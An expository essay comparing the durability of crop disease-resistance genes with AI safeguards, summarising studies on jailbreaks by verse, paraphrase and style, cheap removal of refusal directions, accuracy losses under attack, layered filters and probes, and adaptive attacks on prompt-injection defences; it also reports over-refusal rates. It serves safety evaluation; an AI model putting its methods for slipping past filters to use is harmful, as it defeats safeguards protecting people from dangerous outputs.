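The model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each new word draws on earlier ones, reflected whether it was processing a poem. A simple classifier could use them to tell verse from prose 98.5% of the time, but could predict whether the model's answer would be safe only about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half by guessing.

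Results from one model are weak evidence about others. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) compared prose and verse versions of the same benchmark in 25 models. From prose to verse, the change in the rate of unsafe answers ranged from a rise of 67.9 percentage points to a fall of 1.7. In seven models, the rate rose by less than ten points or fell.

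Better safety training could explain why some models hardly changed, but so could a lack of ability. Within some model families, the smaller models refused more often than the larger ones, and Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to understand the request in a poem. If so, some of the steadiest models would lose this protection as they improved.

### Rewording without disguise

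A cleaner test would change the wording without trying to hide anything. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) came close to this in *How I Aligned Your Model*, a study of safety across dozens of languages. They took harmful requests from WildGuard and HarmBench, produced one main wording and two paraphrases of each request in each language, and compared how often seven open models gave harmful answers.

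| Model | WildGuard, main wording → paraphrases | HarmBench, main wording → paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.2% → 0.3% | 0.4% → 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.4% → 0.5% | 0.4% → 0.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.5% → 3.6% | 4.6% → 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1% → 6.1% | 5.4% → 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.3% → 11.2% | 13.9% → 13.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 9.3% → 10.9% | 11.3% → 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 11.7% → 15.4% | 15.0% → 11.8% |

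On the WildGuard requests, the paraphrases did better than the main wording in every model, by 0.06 to 3.69 percentage points. On the HarmBench requests, they did slightly worse in six of the seven models. Neuwinger and colleagues think this is because a HarmBench request is a single direct sentence, which a paraphrase mostly repeats. A WildGuard request is long and already contains framing meant to get past a refusal, so paraphrasing it changes the framing as well. The large effects come from hiding what a request is about, and if Neuwinger and colleagues are right, saying the same harmful thing in other words does very little against these models.

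The gaps in the WildGuard column vary partly because the models had such different starting rates of harmful answers. Relative to each model's own starting rate, the paraphrases raised harmful answers by between a sixth and a little under a half, and the increase for Qwen3.5 was not unusual. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS differ from the other models because they rarely gave a harmful answer to any version.

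The tradeoff was that GPT-OSS also refused many harmless requests, including 45% of the harmless counterparts of the WildGuard requests. Qwen3.5 refused 17% of them. These figures are probably too high, since human reviewers agreed only 65% of the time that a supposedly harmless request was harmless. Still, a model that refuses anything resembling a harmful request will look robust to rewording whether or not it detects the harmful meaning. Qwen3.5's results are more encouraging because it refused only 3.5% of harmless requests on HarmBench.

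Some variants can also succeed even when the average is low. The team translated and paraphrased each WildGuard request and filled in different details, producing roughly 600 variants per request. For 18% of the requests that Qwen3.5 refused in their original form, at least one variant got a harmful answer. For Olmo, the figure was 93%. The safeguard is therefore much weaker against someone who can keep trying than the table suggests.

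Some recent models barely react to rewording, while others react a good deal. We would expect this if the weakness depends on what safety training covered, but comparing models can't settle the question because they differ in so many other ways. Changing the training of one model is more informative. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several models on refusals and harmless answers in many languages. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate of harmful answers to the multilingual HarmBench requests fell from 15.9% to 1.7%, and in a small Olmo model it fell from 21.5% to 4.3%. Results improved almost as much in languages absent from the training as in those it included.

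This supports the idea that coverage matters and suggests that developers don't have to cover every language individually. But the same process had generated both the training and test requests. The Llama and Olmo models already did well on two outside tests, and their results there changed little, with Llama getting slightly worse on one. The training also raised Olmo's refusal rate on harmless counterparts of HarmBench requests from 2.7% to 28.4% and lowered Llama's score on school maths problems from 84.0% to 67.9%. A further round of training reduced refusals of harmless requests to 19.8% in Olmo and nearly to the starting level in Llama.

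### Style as a cue

Many requests contain a phrase that only sets the form of the answer, such as "create a list of" in "create a list of healthy snacks". In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) removed such phrases from 2,134 harmful test requests, leaving only the subject. Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often when the phrase was present.

Part of that difference may be trivial, because a bare subject isn't clearly a request and a model may have nothing definite to answer. But Xiao and colleagues also found that the phrases that led to harmful answers were especially common in the public instruction data used to train the OLMo models. They suspected that models learn to associate a familiar style with harmless requests, since nearly all the lists and poems people ask for are harmless.

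In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 harmless instructions that either all asked for a list or all asked for a poem. Harmful answers rose most sharply when the harmful request had the same style as the training data. Whether the style phrase came at the start or the end made little difference, but mixing in instructions without it reduced the effect. This may also explain some of the weakening of refusals after harmless fine-tuning, since such data gives the model a lot of practice complying with one kind of request.

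To repair this, Xiao and colleagues added only 50 safety examples, each pairing a harmful request with a safe response, when they fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless instructions in a single style. The next table shows the results for poems. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the rate of harmful answers to requests in that style after fine-tuning.

| Model | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | Safety examples in the matching style |
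|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |

Ordinary safety examples helped, but only the matching ones brought all three models back to where they had started. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that coverage is the deciding factor, because only the style of the safety examples changed, while the model, the fine-tuning data and the kind of safety training stayed the same. The models also did well on styles not in the fine-tuning data. The method assumes that the developer can see which styles dominate that data, which is realistic for a company running its own training. It helps less against a disguise that nobody has thought of yet.

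### Putting requests back into plain language

A developer can convert each request into a form the model already handles well, instead of training the model on every form of language. Keyword filters do this on a small scale when they normalise words before matching them. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to whole requests in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*.

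One definition of a robust safeguard uses pairs of inputs that mean the same thing and are equally harmful, such as a request and its translation. A system is safe across those pairs if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to the other. The definition covers translation, many encodings and splitting a request over several messages, but not attacks that change what a request means.

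Broomfield and colleagues' guardrail has a language model rewrite the input as a plain English instruction, without answering it. The protected model then receives the plain version. If it refuses, the guardrail treats the original input as harmful. The researchers report that this made models refuse significantly more harmful inputs without refusing more harmless ones, though they tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

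If the rewriting model misunderstands a disguised request or tones it down, the protected model receives a harmless request and has no reason to refuse. Broomfield and colleagues therefore recommend a rewriting model at least as capable as the one it protects, the same parity that Wei and colleagues called for in 2023. Broomfield and colleagues used the same model for both jobs in their tests, so every request needed at least one extra run of the model.

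## What does the change cost the attacker?

Disguising a request can get it past a filter but lead to a poor answer, because the model has to decode the disguise as well as answer the question. Pathogens face a similar problem. The molecule that a resistance gene recognises often helps the pathogen infect, so a strain that loses it may escape detection but grow poorly. The more this loss weakens the strain, the longer the resistance gene should remain effective.

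The earlier calculation of how fast an escaped strain spreads assumed that escape was free. Suppose instead that it costs the strain a fraction *c* of its reproduction. If a share *p* of the crop carries the gene, the ratio of escaped to original spores changes in each generation by a factor of

(1 − c) / (1 − p)

The escaped strain becomes more common relative to the original only if the fraction of fitness it loses by escaping, *c*, is smaller than the fraction of the crop that carries the gene, *p*. When half the crop carries the gene, an escaped strain that starts at one in a million needs 20 generations to become as common as the original if it loses no fitness, and about 41 if it loses 30%. When only a tenth of the crop carries the gene, a strain that loses 30% becomes rarer.

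### Rice blight and *Xa7*

The rice gene *Xa7* protects against bacterial blight. The bacterium injects a protein, AvrXa7, into rice cells, where it binds to particular stretches of DNA and switches on the genes beside them. One is *SWEET14*, a sugar-transporter gene that helps the bacterium multiply. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Xa7, a Small Orphan Gene Harboring Promoter Trap for AvrXa7* that *Xa7* has a similar binding site, 27 DNA bases long. AvrXa7 therefore switches on *Xa7* too, and its product kills the cell. When the team damaged the binding site in *Xa7* by gene editing, the rice lost its resistance.

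A bacterium can escape *Xa7* by losing AvrXa7, but it can then no longer switch on *SWEET14*. In *Predicting durability of a disease resistance gene*, Vera Cruz, Bai and colleagues (2000) proposed that how much such a loss weakens the bacterium could help predict how long a resistance gene will last. In their Philippine field trials, strains that escaped *Xa7* through mutations in the AvrXa7 gene caused less disease on ordinary rice. By contrast, losing the protein recognised by another resistance gene, *Xa10*, did not measurably weaken the bacterium, and *Xa10* quickly failed.

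Later results from the same trials complicate this account. Webb, Oña and colleagues (2010), in *A benefit of high temperature*, followed the bacteria for 11 years. In 1993, *Xa7* could stop most strains. By 2004, all the strains sampled from ordinary rice could infect *Xa7* plants. The population was no weaker, and its average lesion on ordinary rice had grown from 20.5 cm to about 26 cm. Most of the strains that could infect *Xa7* plants had only partly lost the function of AvrXa7, and many of them were still fully aggressive.

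That is roughly what the formula predicts. *Xa7* rice filled only 20% of the plots in the first years, so a strain that lost more than 20% of its reproduction by escaping *Xa7* should not have spread.

Yet *Xa7* still worked. In 2003, blight covered 2.6% of the leaf area on *Xa7* rice and 6.9% on ordinary rice. In 2004, the figures were 0.6% and 5.2%, though disease was light that year and the difference was not statistically significant. Webb and colleagues think heat is part of the reason. In growth chambers, strains with a working or partly working AvrXa7 caused about half as much disease on *Xa7* plants in hot conditions as in cooler ones. Heat apparently helps *Xa7* respond to a partly working AvrXa7, and blight is worst in the hot season. The fitness that strains lose by escaping *Xa7* explains the early years of the trial better than the later ones.

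How much escaping *Xa7* weakens the bacterium also varies. In *TAL effectors and the executor R genes*, Zhang, Yin and White (2015) describe laboratory-made versions of AvrXa7 that escape *Xa7* without weakening the bacterium, and other bacterial proteins that switch on *SWEET14* without triggering *Xa7*. *The Xa7 resistance gene guards the rice susceptibility gene SWEET14* reports that *Xa7* also responds to a related protein, PthXo3, so that substitute doesn't help. But many Indian strains already lack AvrXa7 activity, and *Identification and Genome Sequencing of Novel Virulent Strains of Xanthomonas oryzae* describes a Chinese strain that overcomes *Xa7* and two other resistance genes.

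### Cheaper escapes in oilseed rape

The stem canker fungus overcame *Rlm1* in three years, mostly by deleting *AvrLm1*. Huang, Balesdent and colleagues, in *Effects of Leptosphaeria maculans race structure and fitness cost of virulence*, measured how such a loss affects the fungus. They bred pairs of strains that were nearly identical except for one avirulence gene and tested them on rape varieties without the matching resistance gene. In their counts, averaged over five temperatures and two varieties, strains without a recognisable *AvrLm1* caused 45% fewer leaf lesions than strains with one, and strains without a recognisable *AvrLm4* caused 57% fewer.

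So losing *AvrLm1* puts the fungus at a disadvantage in a growth cabinet, but this disadvantage was hard to see in the field. During the 2002/03 season in France, the share of fungus with *AvrLm1* hardly changed between the first leaf spots and the harvest. The share with *AvrLm4* rose from 6% to 20% over the same period, which suggests that strains with *AvrLm4* were outgrowing those without it.

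*Rlm7* also recognises the gene that includes *AvrLm4*, and it has lasted longer than *Rlm1*. French growers began using *Rlm7* in 2004, and according to Petit-Houdenot and Fudal, 4% of the fungus could escape it in 2010 and 19% in 2013. Harm to the fungus from altering the gene probably doesn't fully explain why *Rlm7* has lasted, because breeders put it into varieties that already had other resistance. The single swap that lets the fungus escape *Rlm4* also leaves the protein's overall shape intact. Recognising an important molecule protects a resistance gene only if the pathogen can't alter that molecule without significant harm to itself.

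### Removing refusal from the model

In AI, the counterpart is lost capability. To measure it, Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of the open chat models they studied so that the models could no longer produce the refusal direction, and then gave the original and edited versions the same standard tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the edit for the largest model in each family.

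| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School science (ARC) | School maths (GSM8K) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
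| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

On the first three tests, no score moved by more than 1.5 points, and some went up. Only the TruthfulQA score fell in every model, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That test includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which Arditi and colleagues suggest are close to the topics a model would normally refuse. If so, part of the drop comes from the loss of refusal itself rather than from damage to other abilities.

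The change was also cheap, needing under $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. The later experiments on safety neurons support the same conclusion. But these tests mostly use harmless questions with short answers, so a model could pass them all and still write a muddled long answer. Arditi and colleagues consider each of their own measures flawed.

### Fine-tuning

There is less evidence on fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmful examples removed refusals with minimal loss of general ability, apart from a similar drop on TruthfulQA. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures the loss more directly.

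Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are any good, so Nikolić and colleagues taught models to refuse questions with known answers. They took Llama 3.1 models and made them refuse biology or maths, either by instruction or by fine-tuning. Then they attacked those refusals and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

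Accuracy after the attack is measured only on the questions the model answers, so any remaining refusals don't add to the tax. If a model gets 80% right before the attack, and under attack answers half the questions and gets 60% of those right, the tax is 25%.

Fine-tuning the refusals away largely preserved accuracy in both subjects. But the fine-tuning used ordinary questions and answers in the forbidden subject, which could itself have kept the scores up. Training on ten harmful examples is a harsher attack, and this result doesn't establish that it would preserve accuracy as well.

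### Disguised requests

Disguises can reduce a model's accuracy far more. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) took two that had worked against an earlier version of Anthropic's filters and applied them to GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right without a disguise, 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options, so the first disguise removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers were more worried by the gap between the two results, because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

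Nikolić and colleagues found even larger differences among eight kinds of attack. In one maths test, an attack that had another model repeatedly rewrite the request cut accuracy by 91%, which would take Llama 3.1 70B from about 94% to about 8%. Filling the prompt with examples of compliant answers barely reduced accuracy. There was no clear relation between how successful an attack was at getting answers and how good those answers were.

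The team also tested refusals a developer had trained into a model. They reworded school maths problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. As a control, they made versions about unicorns and potions and kept only the problems the model solved in that form, so strange wording alone couldn't explain a wrong answer. Some attacks got the model to answer over 99% of the problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

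The tax was no lower for more capable models in these experiments. It was about as high for the Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for the one with 8 billion. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that more capable models lost less accuracy. They applied 28 attacks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology. For each attack they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason.

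The mix of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 attacks that Zhu and colleagues tested encoded the text, and stronger models are better at decoding. In a sample of transcripts, models that decoded the question more reliably also answered more accurately. Nikolić and colleagues tried few encoding attacks, and greater ability may not help much if rewriting has garbled the question. But Zhu and colleagues also found that the other nine attacks reduced performance much less in the next model up from Haiku 4.5 than in Haiku 4.5 itself. Their study is the better guide to current models, although it covered only one company's models and assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

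An average over 28 attacks also hides the most important one. Most of the 28 rarely got past the filters Anthropic was using, regardless of how much they reduced the model's accuracy. Some elaborate encodings got past them more often but reduced accuracy by about a third. One automated attack got past the filters on 92–100% of a small set of harmful biology requests and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. Zhu and colleagues think it works by adding text that makes the filter misclassify the request but leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the added text and answer normally. The versions that worked best against the filter reduced accuracy no more than the others did.

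### Willingness and competence

Attack success rates mostly measure whether a model will answer, not whether it can answer well. Zhu and colleagues cite several studies in which jailbroken models appeared to comply but gave vague or invented answers. Nikolić and colleagues further distinguish between recovering a model's original abilities and those abilities being useful for harm. Their experiments address only whether the abilities are recovered.

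Getting past a refusal can at best recover what the model already knows. In the tests by Nikolić and colleagues, the best attacks brought accuracy back to about its original level, so the added refusals had hidden the models' knowledge without damaging it. On biosecurity questions, the smallest Llama model got 69.5% right before it was taught to refuse, and the largest got 82.8%. An attacker who removed every refusal from the smallest model would therefore still have a less accurate model on these questions than the largest one.

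Small losses in accuracy also add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get all ten steps of a task right about 60% of the time. If a disguise lowers its accuracy at each step by 7.7%, that falls to about 27%. This calculation ignores the chance to notice and fix mistakes, which real users and models have. Still, it is consistent with a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, in which a subset of the attacks cut Opus 4.6's performance on a multi-step biology task by 40% on average.

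### What the costs predict

Removing the refusal direction costs almost nothing, so refusals in an open-weight model should last only until someone removes them, which happens within days of release for popular models. Fine-tuning probably costs almost as little. If so, a hosted model that customers can fine-tune will keep its refusals only as long as the company's checks on training jobs stop customers from removing them.

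Filters are harder to predict, because attackers lose a great deal with some disguises and almost nothing with others, and they need only one that works well. The average loss is a poor guide to how long a filter will last. That depends on how long it takes someone to find a disguise that works with little loss, and on how quickly the company responds.

The findings on Claude also suggest that an unchanged filter can become less protective as models improve, because a disguise that ruins a weak model's answers may barely affect those of its successor. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on disguises making a model's answers worse when they argue that the model is safe to release.

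## Do several safeguards hold where one falls?

Breeders and AI companies both respond to easy escapes by adding more protections. Breeders combine several resistance genes in one variety, and a company may combine a model's trained refusals with filters on requests and answers. The case for this is that the chance of escaping every protection is the product of the small chances of escaping each one, which is true only if the escapes are independent.

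### Two escapes in one spore

Suppose that one spore in a million carries a mutation that escapes resistance gene A, and that a different, equally rare mutation escapes gene B. A population that releases ten billion spores in a season will include about 10,000 that escape A and 10,000 that escape B. If the mutations are independent, only one spore in a trillion has both, so the expected number of double escapes is

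10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01

A variety with one of the genes would face thousands of spores able to infect it in its first season, while a variety with both would face one such spore about every hundred seasons.

Now suppose nearby farmers grow a variety with gene A alone. Spores that escape A thrive there, and after some years they make up 1% of the population, or 100 million of the ten billion. Each needs only one more mutation to infect the pyramid, so the expected number of double escapes rises from 0.01 to 100. Even if only one spore in 10,000 could already escape A, we would expect one double escape per season.

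A pyramid also fails if one mutation escapes both genes. In oilseed rape, the loss of *AvrLm1* escapes both *Rlm1* and *LepR3*, so a variety carrying both would have little more protection against that change than a variety carrying one. Even if only 1% of the mutations that escape A also escape B, the made-up population contains 100 double escapes instead of 0.01.

### Simulated rust epidemics

Testing these strategies in real fields would take large areas and many years, so researchers mostly simulate them. In *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding*, Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues (2018) compared four ways to use two resistance genes against a fungus resembling cereal rust: combining both genes in one variety (a pyramid), planting them in different fields (a mosaic), mixing two varieties within each field, or alternating the varieties over time. They ran 180,000 simulations, each covering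 48 growing seasons on about 150 fields. Some fields always grew a variety with neither gene.

When a spore had a one in ten million chance of gaining the ability to escape a gene, no pyramid failed, while every other strategy sometimes lost one or both genes. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team chose that probability after trial runs in which pyramids never failed.

At a probability of one in 10,000, the other strategies lost both genes within the first season in almost every run, but 30% of the pyramids lasted all 48 years. Strains able to infect the pyramid appeared after about half a year on average, but took about 24 years to establish themselves. They arose in fields without resistance, where their mutations could put them at a disadvantage, and had to survive the break between seasons and reach a resistant field.

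Pyramids did worse on one measure. When each escape reduced the fungus's ability to infect ordinary plants by 75%, a strain that escaped both genes established itself in 49% of the pyramid runs, 11% of the mosaic runs and 9% of the mixture runs. Such a strain has two handicaps, and escaping both genes gives it an advantage only on plants that carry both. In a mosaic, strains with one handicap outcompete it. But the mosaics had usually lost each gene to a separate strain by then, so a mosaic is more useful for preventing a doubly adapted strain than for keeping the genes working.

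The simulations also favour pyramids because they assume that no strain can escape either gene at the start, that the two mutations are independent, and that the fungus cannot combine escapes by sexual reproduction. Rimbaud and colleagues note that, in practice, breeders often add new genes to ones already in use. They cite other models in which the advantage of pyramids was much smaller when adapted strains were present at the start. They knew of only one experiment that compared the main strategies. It tested them against worms that attack pepper roots, and the pyramid did best.

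### Filters that miss the same requests

The same arithmetic applies to filters. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same requests, both miss 5%, and the second filter adds nothing. For anything in between, the share that both miss is

0.05² + φ × 0.05 × 0.95

where φ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the share to 0.73%, nearly three times the figure for independent filters.

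Two filters can miss the same requests even if different people built them in different ways, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose each filter misses 1% of easy requests and 41% of hard ones, and a tenth of requests are hard. Each filter then misses 5% of all requests. If the errors are independent within each group, about 17% of hard requests and 1.7% of all requests get past both filters. The overall figure is almost seven times the 0.25% you would get by multiplying the two 5% miss rates.

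Software engineers met this problem long before chat models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's work on multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson found that the teams' mistakes were not independent. The paper also cites evidence that when models from different vendors both get a case wrong, they usually give the same wrong answer, so adding a second AI filter from another company may not solve the problem either.

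*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured the overlap for seven safeguards on one open model. For a baseline, the researchers ran the same attack twice on the undefended model and compared which requests succeeded. The correlation was 0.62, because some requests were easier to get answered than others. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that baseline. Adjusting for request difficulty removed 71% of the association among pairs that didn't include the main safety classifier. Much of the overlap therefore came from differences in request difficulty, as in the made-up example, and the experiment could not show that particular pairs of safeguards shared a weakness.

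The study also found that most of the seven safeguards did very little, so anyone who installed them all would be relying mostly on the safety classifier. The classifier cut attack success from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard, which tests whether small changes to a request alter the outcome, cut it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. The classifier let through 19% of a second type of attack, which used a thirtieth of the search effort.

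### An attacker who keeps trying

An average miss rate is measured on a fixed set of requests, but an attacker can choose which requests to send and how often. If two filters together miss 0.25% of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success. If the successful attempt is a universal jailbreak, it will keep working on other questions, so the 0.25% rate no longer describes the attacker's chances.

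An attacker may also be able to defeat the filters one at a time. With a 5% chance of getting past each filter, finding a request that beats both at once takes 400 attempts on average. If the attacker can find a way past one filter and keep using it while working on the other, the average falls to 40, or 20 for each filter. A pathogen can overcome two resistance genes in the same way, by first adapting to plants that carry only one of them. This approach only works if the attacker can tell when a request has made progress, so a service that reveals which filter blocked a request loses part of the benefit of having two.

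Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested how much repeated attempts help an attacker. They protected two small open models with two kinds of added instruction, one that marks the user's text as data and one that reminds the model of its safety rules. Their layered defence used both, then had the model check its own answer in a fresh context. The table gives the share of 300 harmful requests that succeeded, first with one fixed prompt each and then with up to ten attempts by an attacking model.

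| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed → adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% → 74.3% | 21.7% → 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% → 60.3% | 8.0% → 16.3% |
| Marking text as data | 20.3% → 56.7% | 7.0% → 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% → 45.0% | 4.0% → 11.7% |

The layered defence had the lowest failure rate in every column, but on Qwen it still failed on nearly half of the requests. On Llama, the two instructions appeared equally good in the fixed test, but when the attacker could retry, marking the text failed about twice as often as the other instruction.

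Most of the attacker's gain on Qwen came from repeated attempts rather than from studying the replies. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who never saw a reply beat the layered defence on 41, while one who saw the replies beat it on 48.

Bayoumi and colleagues argue that the two instructions fail on largely the same requests, since 73% of the requests that beat the marking on Qwen also beat the reminder. But 60.3% of all requests beat the reminder, so the overlap would have been about 60% even if the failures were independent. The fixed test is better evidence, because 18.3% of requests succeeded with both instructions in place, barely fewer than the 20.3% with marking alone. If each instruction had independently reduced success by its usual proportion, about 14% would have succeeded. Adding the check on the answer lowered the rate to 9.7%. Both instructions work only if the model obeys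 them while it processes the attacker's text, whereas the check's input doesn't include that text.

A layer that can switch off the others is a single point of failure, however many layers come after it. In an earlier design, a classifier decided which requests needed protection. It passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

Extra layers also block more harmless requests. On harmless questions chosen to resemble harmful ones, the layered defence raised wrongful refusals from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Most of the added refusals came from the instructions rather than the check on the answer, so a combination that wrongly refuses fewer requests may be possible.

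### From two filters to one

Human attackers have tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers much more extensively. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that filtered both requests and answers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

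The prototype refused about 44% of normal traffic, which made it far too strict for ordinary use. A later version, built to block information on chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the testers had not attacked it.

In a sample of the testers' attempts, the model gave harmful answers to about 14% with only its own safety training, 2% with the request filter added and 0.5% with both filters. The answer filter therefore stopped about three quarters of the harmful answers that got past the request filter. Showing that the filters' errors were independent would also require knowing how much the answer filter missed by itself. The testers had often softened the question in these attempts, and even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of them.

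One reported attack appeared to defeat the prototype completely. The cause was a software error. The answer filter correctly flagged the output, but the program around it still let up to 128 more tokens through.

In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that hid the harmful request from one filter and disguised the answer from the other. The answer filter checked answers without the request, which was sometimes the only clue to what a disguised answer meant. So the team replaced the pair with one filter that checks the answer together with the request. They then built a two-stage version that uses less compute, and a final version that also uses the model's internal activations.

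For each system, paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got answers to at least six of the questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. A universal jailbreak had to succeed on all eight.

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers |
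|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 4 |
| One filter reading question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

One filter that checks the whole exchange may therefore protect better than two that each check half, so more layers may not always be safer. But the comparison is imperfect because the single filter used a larger model to assess answers, which made it about 50% more expensive to run, and it protected a different version of Claude.

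The counts are also too small to show whether the single filter is better than the old pair. If it were no better, we would expect about four serious failures in 226,000 queries, and would see two or fewer by chance about a quarter of the time. That calculation treats every query as an independent trial, but one skilled tester may account for several failures, so the uncertainty is larger.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Paid testers also found none in the two-stage version, over almost three times as many queries, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's result is encouraging, but it comes from a smaller test and can't rule out that outside experts would find a universal jailbreak there too.

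### Probes inside the model

The final system includes a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the protected model's activations as the model writes. Because the model already computes these activations, the probe adds almost no computation. It also uses different input from an external filter, which processes only the text.

Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks to test whether a probe and an external filter make more independent errors than two external filters do. The probe's scores were less correlated with an external filter's scores than two external filters' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with an external filter also reduced successful attacks much more than combining the two external filters did. This is good evidence that adding a different kind of safeguard helps more than adding another of the same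 kind.

However, the attackers had not targeted the probe, and the team chose the weights for combining the scores using the same data it tested on. Changing the input can also change the activations, as the string that suppressed the refusal direction in a Qwen model did. According to *Evaluate the Stack*, five of the safeguards in the seven-safeguard study made no measurable difference, including both probes. Anthropic's probe used every layer of the model and did worse when the team restricted it to fewer.

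In the final system, a high score from one safeguard isn't always enough to block an exchange. The probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the external filter, and the decision then depends on a weighted average of their scores. An attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the filter, and when an exchange does reach it, a low score from one safeguard can outweigh a high score from the other.

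Blocking an exchange whenever either safeguard flags it would make the system less dependent on each one, but it would also combine their false alarms. If each wrongly blocked a different 1% of harmless exchanges, users would see 2% blocked. In a month-long trial on real conversations, the system Anthropic chose flagged 0.05% of traffic, without acting on the flags.

### Twelve defences, mostly tested alone

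*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a much bleaker result. The team, which included members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and did not tightly limit computing power.

| Type of defence | Number | Success of adaptive attacks |
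|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | Every case for one; 76% for the other, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

In a competition with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario they tried. The team's automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of those scenarios. Two of the defences that add instructions had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed set.

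Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, so the 12 results mostly show that single layers fail. The checks that rely on a secret come closest to two layers, because the attacker has to fool the check and redirect the model with the same text, but they failed too. The team also states that its attacks kept working when it combined several filters. But three of the four filters were small language models trained in much the same way on similar examples, so they probably miss many of the same attacks.

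The attackers' task was often easier than the one Anthropic set. Most of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model processes for a user. One successful injection can be enough to leak a file, while a universal jailbreak has to work on many questions. The automated attack on the filters also received their confidence scores, which an outsider would not normally see.

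The two sets of results are compatible. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break a defence at all, while Cunningham and colleagues measured how often paid testers broke one. A safeguard can take a great deal of work to defeat and still fail Nasr and colleagues' stricter standard.

### Tests of released models in 2026

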